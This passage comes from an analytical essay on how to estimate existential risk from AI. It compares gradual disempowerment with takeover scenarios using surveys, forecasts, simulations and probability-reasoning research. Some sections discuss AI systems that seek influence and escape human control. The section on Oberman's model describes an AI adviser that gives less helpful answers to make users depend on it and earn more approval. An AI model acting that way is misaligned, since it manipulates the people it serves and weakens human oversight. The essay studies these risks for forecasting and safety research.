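| Influence-seeking systems (the second part of Christiano's story) | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals (the first part of his story) | AI systems pursue measurable goals instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
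| War | AI makes a war between humans more likely or more destructive |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |

Respondents could also give some probability to "other scenarios". The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". These medians need not add up to 100%, even if each person's answers do. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals is the closest to structural risk, and its average of 18% was at least as high as those of the other four named scenarios.

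Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about a fair die), and the median rating was 2.

Respondents described some of their "other scenarios" in comments, and most of these had never been made public. The survey came seven months before Critch's production web and more than four years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, so part of that 20% may reflect arguments like these. The true share could be larger, since people tend to underestimate causes that aren't listed.

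All these percentages are shares of the risk. To get its size, one also needs the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe at all:

P(catastrophe by one route) = P(catastrophe) × P(that route given catastrophe)

Two researchers could give the same survey answer, assigning 18% of the total risk to the easy-to-measure scenario, and still disagree about how likely that scenario is. If one thinks the total risk is 2% and the other thinks it is 50%, the first gives the scenario a 0.36% chance of happening and the second gives it 9%.

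A scenario's share of the total risk can also grow while its own probability stays the same. Suppose takeover has an 8% chance, slow displacement has a 2% chance, and they never happen together. Slow displacement is 20% of the total risk. If better alignment research cuts the chance of takeover to 3%, slow displacement becomes 40% of the total, although its own chance is still 2%. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. The researchers who ran the survey pointed out that these respondents might only have come to expect some other scenario to happen first.

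Multiplying the average share from this survey by an average estimate of the total risk from another can badly overstate the risk from slow displacement if the people who give high totals give low shares. Suppose one person puts the total at 60% and attributes 5% of it to slow displacement, while another puts the total at 2% and attributes 40%. Their own estimates for slow displacement are 3% and 0.8%, which average 1.9%, but multiplying their average total (31%) by their average share (22.5%) gives about 7%.

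Mixed cases cause a further problem. The survey counted a catastrophe under easy-to-measure goals only if neither of the first two scenarios happened. For example, a 10% total risk might consist of 3% for takeover alone, 3% for slow displacement alone, and 4% for slow displacement that makes a takeover possible. The survey's rule would attribute 30% of the total risk to slow displacement, even though slow displacement plays a part in 70% of it.

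### Later surveys

No later survey of experts seems to have divided existential risk among routes in the same way, but some have asked related questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts read one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts thought that if companies and governments carry on as they are, competitive dynamics have a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, and dangerous AI capabilities have a 21.5% chance. With practical safety measures, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%.

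These estimates are probabilities of harm, not shares of it, but the harm can be far less than existential. More than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, as does a financial loss of more than $100 billion. That loss is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and he thought even the larger amount fell far short of humans losing control. The 24 risks also overlap. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and those chances add up to at least 180%. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems, so some of the catastrophes under that heading could be takeovers.

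Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely primary cause from a list of four. Loss of control over AI received 88% of the answers. Competitive pressures, which included companies automating human labour until people depend on AI, received 10%.

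That 10% is a share of answers, not of the risk. If every model assigned 60% of the risk to loss of control and 40% to competition, all of them would choose loss of control. Kauk also doubts that the models' answers were independent, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers are better evidence of what people have written about AI than of what AI will do.

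According to *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of researchers' views, the most common story of existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI. Some respondents took a more structural view, emphasising instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of human institutions. A story's popularity doesn't show how likely its supporters think it is.

### Overall estimates

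A holistic estimate is quick to give and can cover every route at once, including gradual losses that occur without a catastrophe, which Sienicki and Sienicki put in a separate term. The table compares two surveys with estimates from two people who stress structural risk.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, in a 2023 survey that Kauk used for comparison | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline |
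| 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| Critch, 2024 | 50% | Extinction after people gradually cede control to AI |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | 70–80% | Destruction by 2100 of almost everything he values |

A single estimate in the summit survey could combine several judgements. One person thought extinction was less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a loss of control as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. Nobody asked respondents to divide their estimates by route. 73% did want more resources for preventing humans from using AI to seize power, but that reflects how neglected they thought the problem was as well as how likely. In the discussion of the results,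 a critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests who largely shared one outlook.

Critch gives industrial dehumanization a 50% probability, in addition to 35% for loss of control, and he confirmed in a comment that his total is 85%. One copy of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* gives 44% for 2030 to 2040 and describes it as 80% of the industrial dehumanization figure. But 80% of 50% is 40%, which is the number in another copy. The totals of 55% and 90% that follow from the 44% are therefore too high.

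He thinks humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding extinction from loss of control. If it does, his estimates imply a 50/65, or about 77%, chance that it dies out through industrial dehumanization. If AI escapes control and then replaces human industry, he counts the extinction under loss of control.

He calls the attitude behind industrial dehumanization "successionism", and expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines as humanity's successors and to gain power from the change until they die out too. His evidence is hundreds of conversations with colleagues, which he says suggest that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, are already comfortable with human extinction. But his colleagues are not a random sample, and a minority with such views would still have to overcome everyone else. One commenter argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would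 strongly oppose extinction, so the harder problem may be agreeing that it is coming.

Critch concluded in about 2016 that people would neglect risks involving many AI systems because such risks are "harder to operationalize", meaning harder to define clearly enough to study.

Duvenaud's estimate is harder to split between sudden and gradual disempowerment. When Wiblin asked him to do so, he gave only the total. He had just said that in the most likely future, he thought, gradual disempowerment would go some way before alignment failed or a much faster takeover happened. His main reason for pessimism is competition. He argues that every kind of animal has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die out, and that people will by default give way to more competitive beings that care about little besides growth.

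Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument against a future in which people keep a small income from the machine economy forever. He also counts a future as doom if interesting AI beings flourish but most people, including his family, have died. When Wiblin asked how much lower his estimate would be if such a future counted as good, Duvenaud said it would be only 5% or 10%, mostly for the chance that one stable power takes over and gets its values wrong. Most of his 70–80% therefore depends on a judgement about which futures are good, and someone who shared all his expectations but not that judgement could report a risk of 5% or 10%.

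### Simulations

System dynamics is a way to simulate processes that feed back on themselves. The engineer Jay Forrester developed it at MIT in the 1950s. A modeller chooses quantities that build up or run down, such as capital or pollution, and writes equations for how each one changes the others. A computer then calculates them period by period. The two-domain model of the economy and the state is a very small example. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a famous large one, modelled population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Its standard run ended in collapse during the twenty-first century, while some runs with different policies levelled off.

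A single run of a simulation such as Sahoo's shows one possible course of events, including how many years people take to lose influence. To get a probability, the modeller can choose a range for each uncertain quantity, run the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and count how many runs end in disaster. If 2,500 out of 10,000 runs do, the estimated risk is 25%.

That 25% holds only if the equations and the ranges are about right. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is a good description, and that the risk is 5% if it isn't, should put the overall risk at 0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 5%, or 13%. More runs would make the 25% more precise but wouldn't help her judge whether the 40% is reasonable. Simulation is most useful for finding out which quantities matter, because a modeller can change one at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

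Researchers have begun to build models that could serve this purpose. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a model of selection among AI systems, including the spread of patterns that seek to expand their own influence. The modellers think it may be possible to adapt the model to gradual disempowerment, but they have not tried. Duvenaud is enthusiastic about simulations in which language models play the inhabitants of a village or a small economy. These are much more detailed than ordinary economic models, and he hopes they will help explain what makes political arrangements stable, though he calls them ridiculously oversimplified. The simulated villagers may also behave as people do in the language models' training text, which contains no real examples of a society that has stopped needing human labour.

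### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can use a conditional question to connect something they will soon observe with a catastrophe that may be decades away. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that labour's share of American output falls below 50% by 2032, and they put the risk of permanent disempowerment at 20% if it does and 8% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 8%, or 9.2%, and in 2032 they will know whether to move to 20% or 8%.

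Manifold's question about administrative disempowerment has this form. The method doesn't require a complete chain of premises, and it can show a group which early events its members consider most informative. However, forecasters can check only the first part of the forecast soon. Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, and a question about 2100 gives today's forecasters little reward for accuracy.

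Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause and effect. Strict legal limits on AI companies' political spending could reduce the risk, but forecasters might still give a higher risk in futures with those limits, because governments would probably pass them only after the companies had become alarmingly powerful.

Some of the work needed to write better questions has started. Duvenaud says that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus, is helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Its designers have to turn vague claims, such as that people can no longer advocate for their interests, into measurable ones. Duvenaud considers this very hard because it requires defining what a group wants and judging what would have happened otherwise.

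He is also working on a way to test forecasts that don't fit into a simple question. He and several others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, are trying to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. They would ask it how likely various headlines from 1940 are, check its answers against the real headlines, and improve their method. They could then apply the method to a model trained on text up to 2025 to predict headlines from 2035. This could provide the track record that most long-range forecasts lack. But success with 1940 would be weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most human work, because no comparable change happened between 1930 and 1940.

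### Storylines from climate science

Climate scientists face a similar difficulty when they study local weather. They understand well how warming adds heat and moisture to the air, but their models often give different results for how winds and storm tracks will shift. A probability for a particular flood combines what they understand well with what they don't. Theodore Shepherd and others therefore developed the storyline approach, in which they describe a physically consistent course of events and study its consequences without first giving it a probability.

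For example, they may ask how much heavier the rain in a past storm was because the air and sea were warmer. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so they can give a useful answer even if nobody knows whether such storms will become more frequent. A city can use that answer to decide how large its drains should be.

A storyline for gradual disempowerment might start with labour's share of output falling to 30% by 2045. Economists could then estimate how much tax revenue governments would lose, political scientists what leverage workers would keep, and lawyers which institutions would still require human consent. Bales similarly assumes a world with many powers and slow change, but the storyline would describe each part in enough detail for specialists to check.

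The method would improve understanding of what happens if the story begins as described, but not of how likely the story is. A grantmaker therefore could not use it alone to decide whether work on gradual disempowerment deserves more money than work on takeover. Detailed stories also tend to seem more probable than they are. Climate storylines rely on well-tested physics, but nobody has equally reliable laws for how a government treats citizens whose work it no longer needs, and this is the method's greatest weakness here.

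### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in current AI use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could move the user in one of these directions, for instance if Claude confirms a delusion, decides who is right in a quarrel, or writes every message the user sends to a partner.

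The researchers used one AI model to screen out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human's.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
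| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken distorted actions | 0.018% |

The researchers found no sign that a user had actually made distorted value judgements. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they depend on users mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message written by AI and regrets it a week later may never tell the AI. The rates also come from one company's product, and about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made both the assistant and the models that rated it.

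Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. But the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to reveal personal problems.

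Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others, which matters because companies use such ratings to train their models. However, when the researchers selected responses using a model that Anthropic had trained to predict good ones, this neither reduced disempowering answers nor increased them much.

### A model of growing reliance

Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* concerns how such ratings could lead an AI adviser to make someone depend on it. In his model, the state of the relationship is ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes as follows:

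ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's latest message encourages it. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which has no effect on reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that increases it. The less helpful answer immediately loses the adviser some approval. But people who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more, so it may later gain more approval than it lost.

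In Oberman's main example, encouraging reliance costs 0.1 units of approval and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Reliance doesn't fade, so the adviser gains 0.01 units in every later round. It values each round 5% less than the one before. If the system forgets the person after 15 rounds, the gains add up to

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^14) = 0.097

This sum is less than the cost, so the adviser does best by answering helpfully. With 16 rounds the sum is 0.102, and encouraging reliance becomes the better policy. Without any reset, the adviser would encourage reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. A safety check on the first day would find nothing wrong, because no single message does much harm.

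Oberman chose these numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them. The thumbs-up data from Claude suggest that one of them could be too optimistic. If users like the answers that encourage reliance, the adviser loses nothing by giving them, and even a very short relationship would give it a reason to do so. He also says his guarantees are "per-relationship, not systemic". A company or government could limit how much one person relies on an adviser, but its own staff may be relying on advisers too.

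### Why a measured rate is not a probability of catastrophe

The rate of 0.076% is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose 100,000 people have 1,000 conversations each. At that rate, 76,000 of the conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. These could involve 76,000 people once each, or 76 people in every conversation they have. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

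A society can also lose influence through conversations that the study counts as safe. Software development accounted for about 40% of use, and its rate of moderate or severe potential was below 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. A programmer who lets AI write all her code can still have accurate beliefs and act on her own values, but if her employer then finds it doesn't need her, she loses economic power in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. Conversely, a person could follow terrible advice about a boyfriend without affecting who controls the economy.

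Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two kinds of disempowerment could be connected. Before AI replaces people completely, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams express human values less faithfully, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want. Their study did not test this idea. Testing it would require tracking what the teams produce and whether it displaces other work.

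A forecaster can still learn from the rates if she knows how strongly they are connected to the outcome. Suppose she gives gradual disempowerment a 10% chance this century, and then learns that the rate of severe cases has doubled. If she would expect such a rise in 60% of futures that end in disempowerment and 50% of those that don't, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 12%

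If she would expect it in only 20% of the futures without disempowerment, the answer is 25%. With a larger sample of conversations, she could measure more exactly how much the rate had risen, but she still wouldn't know whether to use the 50% or the 20%. To decide, she would need evidence about how people who depend on AI in their private lives behave as workers, voters and officials.

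## Whether a missing decomposition points to lower or higher risk

Nobody seems to have published a step-by-step probability for gradual disempowerment. A sceptic might take this as a sign that the argument would fail if someone wrote out its steps. A believer might answer that the danger is too complex for such a calculation, and that this complexity makes it worse. Both treat the absence as evidence about the size of the risk, and we can use probability theory to work out how strong that evidence is.

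### What the absence is worth as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. So a forecaster has to compare how likely a missing decomposition is if the risk is high with how likely it is if the risk is low.

Suppose, for illustration, that she starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high. If it is, she thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody would have published a decomposition by now. If it is low, she puts that chance at 80%. Bayes' rule gives

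(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 22%

Her probability of a high risk has risen by two percentage points. If she swapped the 90% and the 80%, it would fall to 18%. The change is small either way because she expected the decomposition to be missing whether the risk was high or low. Most of the likely reasons for leaving it out, such as an outcome that is hard to define or an author's wish to describe a mechanism, have little to do with the size of the risk.

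To move from 20% to 50%, she would have to think a missing decomposition is four times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. If she puts the chance that it is missing at 90% when the risk is high, she would have to put it at 22.5% when the risk is low. She would then have to believe that, if the risk were low, somebody would probably have published the calculation already, which is hard to believe when so few researchers work on the subject.

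A missing decomposition could point slightly toward higher or lower risk. A world with many routes to disaster and strong feedback might be both more dangerous and harder to describe as a chain of steps. But someone who worked through the steps and got a tiny probability might not bother to publish it.

A serious attempt that failed would be much better evidence. Suppose a capable team spends a year looking for a plausible chain of events leading to gradual disempowerment and can't find one. If the forecaster thinks this failure has a 30% chance of happening when the risk is high and an 80% chance when it is low, her probability of high risk falls from 20% to 8.6%. But she should first ask why the team failed. If feedback loops would have made the team fail almost regardless of the risk, she might have to raise the 30% to 70%, and her answer would be 18%.

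Some teams may have tried to find a plausible chain, failed, and told no one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one team did the work and would have published any plausible chain it found, and that otherwise nobody would have published anything. With the same 30% and 80% failure rates, silence is 93% likely if the risk is high and 98% likely if it is low. The forecaster's probability that the risk is high then falls from 20% to 19.2%. The possibility of unreported failures is therefore a reason to doubt only slightly more that the risk is high, unless she has grounds to think that many people have tried.

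### How a story can make a risk look larger

The best argument for a lower risk is that readers can miss a weak step in prose. Suppose a catastrophe needs six things to happen. Five have a 90% chance each, given the earlier ones, and the sixth has a 5% chance, so the catastrophe has about a 3% chance. If a writer argues well for the five and passes over the sixth, readers may think the catastrophe is more likely than not, since the five alone multiply to 59%.

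The structural arguments may contain such a step. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI will replace most human labour and thought, but does not include this prediction in its six claims. Critch's production web requires the companies' real objectives to conflict with human survival.

However, critics have not needed numbers to find weak points in these arguments. Carl Shulman questioned whether a partial failure could last, and Jedlička objected that the gradual scenarios neglect people's efforts to correct problems. An unstated step may also be a strong one, because writers often leave out what they consider obvious. And a weak step can go unnoticed inside a broad premise even when the chain has numbers, as happened with "correction" in the three-step chain for gradual disempowerment. Missing numbers give a reader reason to look for a weak step, but how far she should lower her estimate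 depends on what she finds.

Readers can also overestimate a story's probability when every step is in plain view. By the chain rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often break this rule. In their best-known experiment, they described a fictional woman, Linda, as single, outspoken and bright, and said she had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

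Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so the researchers tried "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" with another 75 students. Of these, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

Their experiments on forecasting are closer to AI scenarios. In 1982, they gave questions about the following year to 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some judged how likely an outcome was, and others judged how likely the same outcome was together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their answers.

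| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries completely suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

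Adding a cause makes an event more specific, so it can't make the event more probable. But it also makes the event easier to imagine, and the forecasters' average probability estimate for the diplomatic crisis more than tripled. Kasirzadeh's 2040 story similarly links a cyberattack to blackouts, a market crash, riots and wars. A reader who finds each link convincing might think this sequence is more likely than a collapse of civilisation from any cause.

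Writers on takeover also tell detailed stories, so it doesn't follow that people overestimate structural risk in particular. The experiments also don't show which of two inconsistent estimates is wrong. Forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland may have been too confident that relations would survive. Tversky and Kahneman think people overestimate events that fit a familiar pattern, underestimate events that don't, or do both.

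One of their warnings suggests that stories could even make structural risk look too small. They write that judging by scenarios favours an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. An AI system that takes over the world is carrying out a plan, whereas a society that loses control through any of a dozen combinations of bad incentives is more like a plan that fails. A forecaster who pictured only one of those combinations would miss most of the risk.

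A forecaster can partly avoid these errors by dividing up the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of the students gave it the higher percentage. When the researchers also asked a new group of students what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. The rate was 25% when they instead described a sample of 100 men and asked for numbers of men rather than percentages, and 11% when they made both changes.

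Someone judging gradual disempowerment could use this technique without a full chain of premises. She could imagine 100 possible futures and estimate the number in which AI replaces most workers, the number in which people lose most of their influence, and the number in which both happen. Her estimates might still be poor, since nobody can survey the futures, but she would be less likely to make the third number larger than either of the others.

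### How a chain can make a risk look smaller

Some people distrust step-by-step estimates because they expect the answers to be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

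By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. According to Arbital, Silver was probably picturing the later stages as they looked to him in 2015. He should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four, which would have taught Silver that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he had thought. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who puts the failure to use conditional probabilities "first and foremost" among the mistakes people make with this method.

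The entry describes several other ways to get an answer that is too low. People who know about conditional probabilities may still update too little when they only imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They may count a stage that isn't necessary, as Silver did with a party convention fight that never happened. They tend to choose moderate probabilities, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

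| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

A forecaster who gives each of six steps a 70% probability gets 12% overall, and one who gives each step 90% gets 53%. The illustrative six-step chain for gradual disempowerment may give too low an answer because all its probabilities are between 50% and 80%. Its first four steps multiply to 9%, but they would multiply to 41% if each were 80%.

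The mistake about conditional probabilities is also easy to make with a slow process. If AI had replaced most workers by 2060 and most large companies had stopped asking people for approval by 2070, we would have learned that voters and governments were less willing or less able to intervene than many had expected. A forecaster who relied on her present opinion of governments would underestimate the probability of the next step.

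Yudkowsky concludes that this style of reasoning is "a doomed methodology", but his example doesn't support so strong a claim. The chain rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the choice of steps or from the probabilities. Trump's nomination doesn't show that 2% was wrong either, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable. Replacing Silver's 25% for the last two stages with the markets' 75%, while leaving the first four at 50% each, roughly triples the product, from 1.6% to 4.7%. Trump would still have been a long shot in August 2015. Even 4.7% may be too high, since by March traders knew much more than that he had passed four stages.

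Moderate probabilities can also make a product too high. If the right probability for one step is 1% and a cautious forecaster says 10% because 1% sounds overconfident, her final estimate is ten times what it should be. Whether a chain of steps understates a risk therefore depends on whether the steps are mostly very likely or include a very unlikely one, and people who disagree about AI disagree about which is the case.

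The same habit also leads to errors in arguments with many separate routes to disaster. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the multiple stage fallacy in reverse. Someone who gives each of ten independent routes a moderate-sounding 5% gets a total of about 40%, but if the right figure is 1% each, the total should be under 10%. Structural arguments are especially prone to this error because they involve so many routes.

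When someone compares the two kinds of risk, the difference in method may matter more than either number. If she takes a 5% estimate for takeover from a chain of step-by-step probabilities and a 10% estimate for structural catastrophe from a holistic judgment, part of the gap may exist only because the chain gave a lower number than a holistic judgment would have. She could check by also estimating takeover holistically, or by writing a rough chain for the structural risk.

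### What happens when people list the cases

Listing the different ways an outcome could happen often has the opposite effect on people's estimates from dividing it into a chain of steps that must all happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people tend to give an event a higher probability when its description is "unpacked" into specific cases. For example, "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" tends to seem more likely than "death from a natural cause", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

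Support theory explains this by assigning probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Eva and Brooks (1999), in *Generating Support*, give its basic formula:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems to the forecaster. If "AI catastrophe without a takeover" has a support of 1 and "no such catastrophe" has a support of 9, the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If the forecaster then reads a list that includes economic displacement, an automated state and an AI-driven war, the support for catastrophe might rise to 2. The judged probability would then be 2/11, or 18%, although she has learned no new facts.

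Experts do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave an average of 69% to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" combined, although these covered the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

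The wording can also affect decisions. The researchers described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. 20% said yes when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four others.

People who think about AI mainly in terms of takeover may treat structural catastrophe much as the doctors treated "none of the above". In the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, some structural catastrophes fit only under "other scenarios". The fault-tree experiment with car failures suggests a similar bias. On this view, the risk looks small partly because nobody has described it in enough detail, and a fuller account would raise people's estimates.

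But a higher estimate can be less accurate. In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with a heart attack to 52 doctors and asked each doctor to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. Every average was higher than the rate in published medical research. People who separately estimated the probabilities of an economic, a political and a military catastrophe could overstate the total in the same way.

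Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates, either. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found no effect from listing typical cases and lower estimates from listing unusual ones. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which people's estimates for all possible outcomes add up to less than 100%. If these results carry over to AI, giving an example as strange as companies using up the world's oxygen might make structural catastrophe seem less likely than giving no example would.

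Eva and Brooks argue that part of the usual effect may be rational. A person who sees several examples may infer that the category is larger than she had thought, and a larger category should get a higher probability. So a reader has good reason to raise her estimate if *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger she had never considered, but not if it only makes a danger she already knew about more vivid.

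None of this requires a chain of premises. Kulveit and colleagues have unpacked their subject into the economy, culture and the state, and Kasirzadeh lists even more kinds of harm. Readers of those papers may therefore overestimate structural risk, while people who know it only as "other ways AI could go wrong" may underestimate it. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described at a similar level of detail. A forecaster could do this by describing three kinds of takeover and three kinds of structural catastrophe, each in about a paragraph, before assigning probabilities to any.

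### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Any estimate, with or without steps, depends on an argument that may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. To get the overall probability, the reader also needs to estimate how likely the argument is to be sound and how likely the catastrophe is if it isn't.

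They illustrate the formula with an imaginary report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low. They cite research suggesting that if every medical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, authors or editors would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers, and plenty of flawed papers are never retracted.

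The correction matters less for moderate probabilities. A chance of error that small might change 10% to 10.001%. But arguments about a world nobody has seen are far more likely to be flawed than most medical papers, so the correction for AI risk could be large. The following numbers are illustrative.

| Estimate | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is not | Overall risk |
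|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, from a chain | 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.8% |
| The same chain, with a gloomier fallback | 5% | 60% | 15% | 9.0% |
| Structural catastrophe, high holistic estimate | 50% | 30% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Structural catastrophe, very low holistic estimate | 0.1% | 70% | 5% | 1.6% |

Doubt about the argument lowers a very high risk estimate and raises a very low one. Someone who thinks competition will almost certainly destroy humanity should allow for the chance that she has underestimated people's ability to respond. If she instead puts the risk at one in a thousand because nobody has produced a convincing chain of steps, she should allow for the chance that one exists but hasn't been found. For a moderate estimate, like the 5% for takeover, whether doubt raises or lowers it depends on the risk if the argument is wrong.

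The fallback, meaning the risk that remains if the argument fails, is the hardest number to choose. If a takeover argument fails because alignment turns out to be easy, the remaining risk of takeover is low. If it fails because takeover can happen without the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise, the remaining risk may be higher than before. A forecaster who has written out the steps can ask what would follow if each one were wrong, while a forecaster with only a holistic estimate must first work out what her argument was.

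Ord and colleagues make the chance of a sound argument easier to judge by dividing it into three parts: an adequate theory (T), an adequate model based on that theory (M) and correct calculations (C). They assume that arithmetic mistakes are independent of the rest, which gives

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

For gradual disempowerment, the theory might be that people have influence mainly because economies and states need their work. The model would be the choice of steps and the links between them. If the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model 60% and the calculations 99.9%, the argument has about a 48% chance of being sound.

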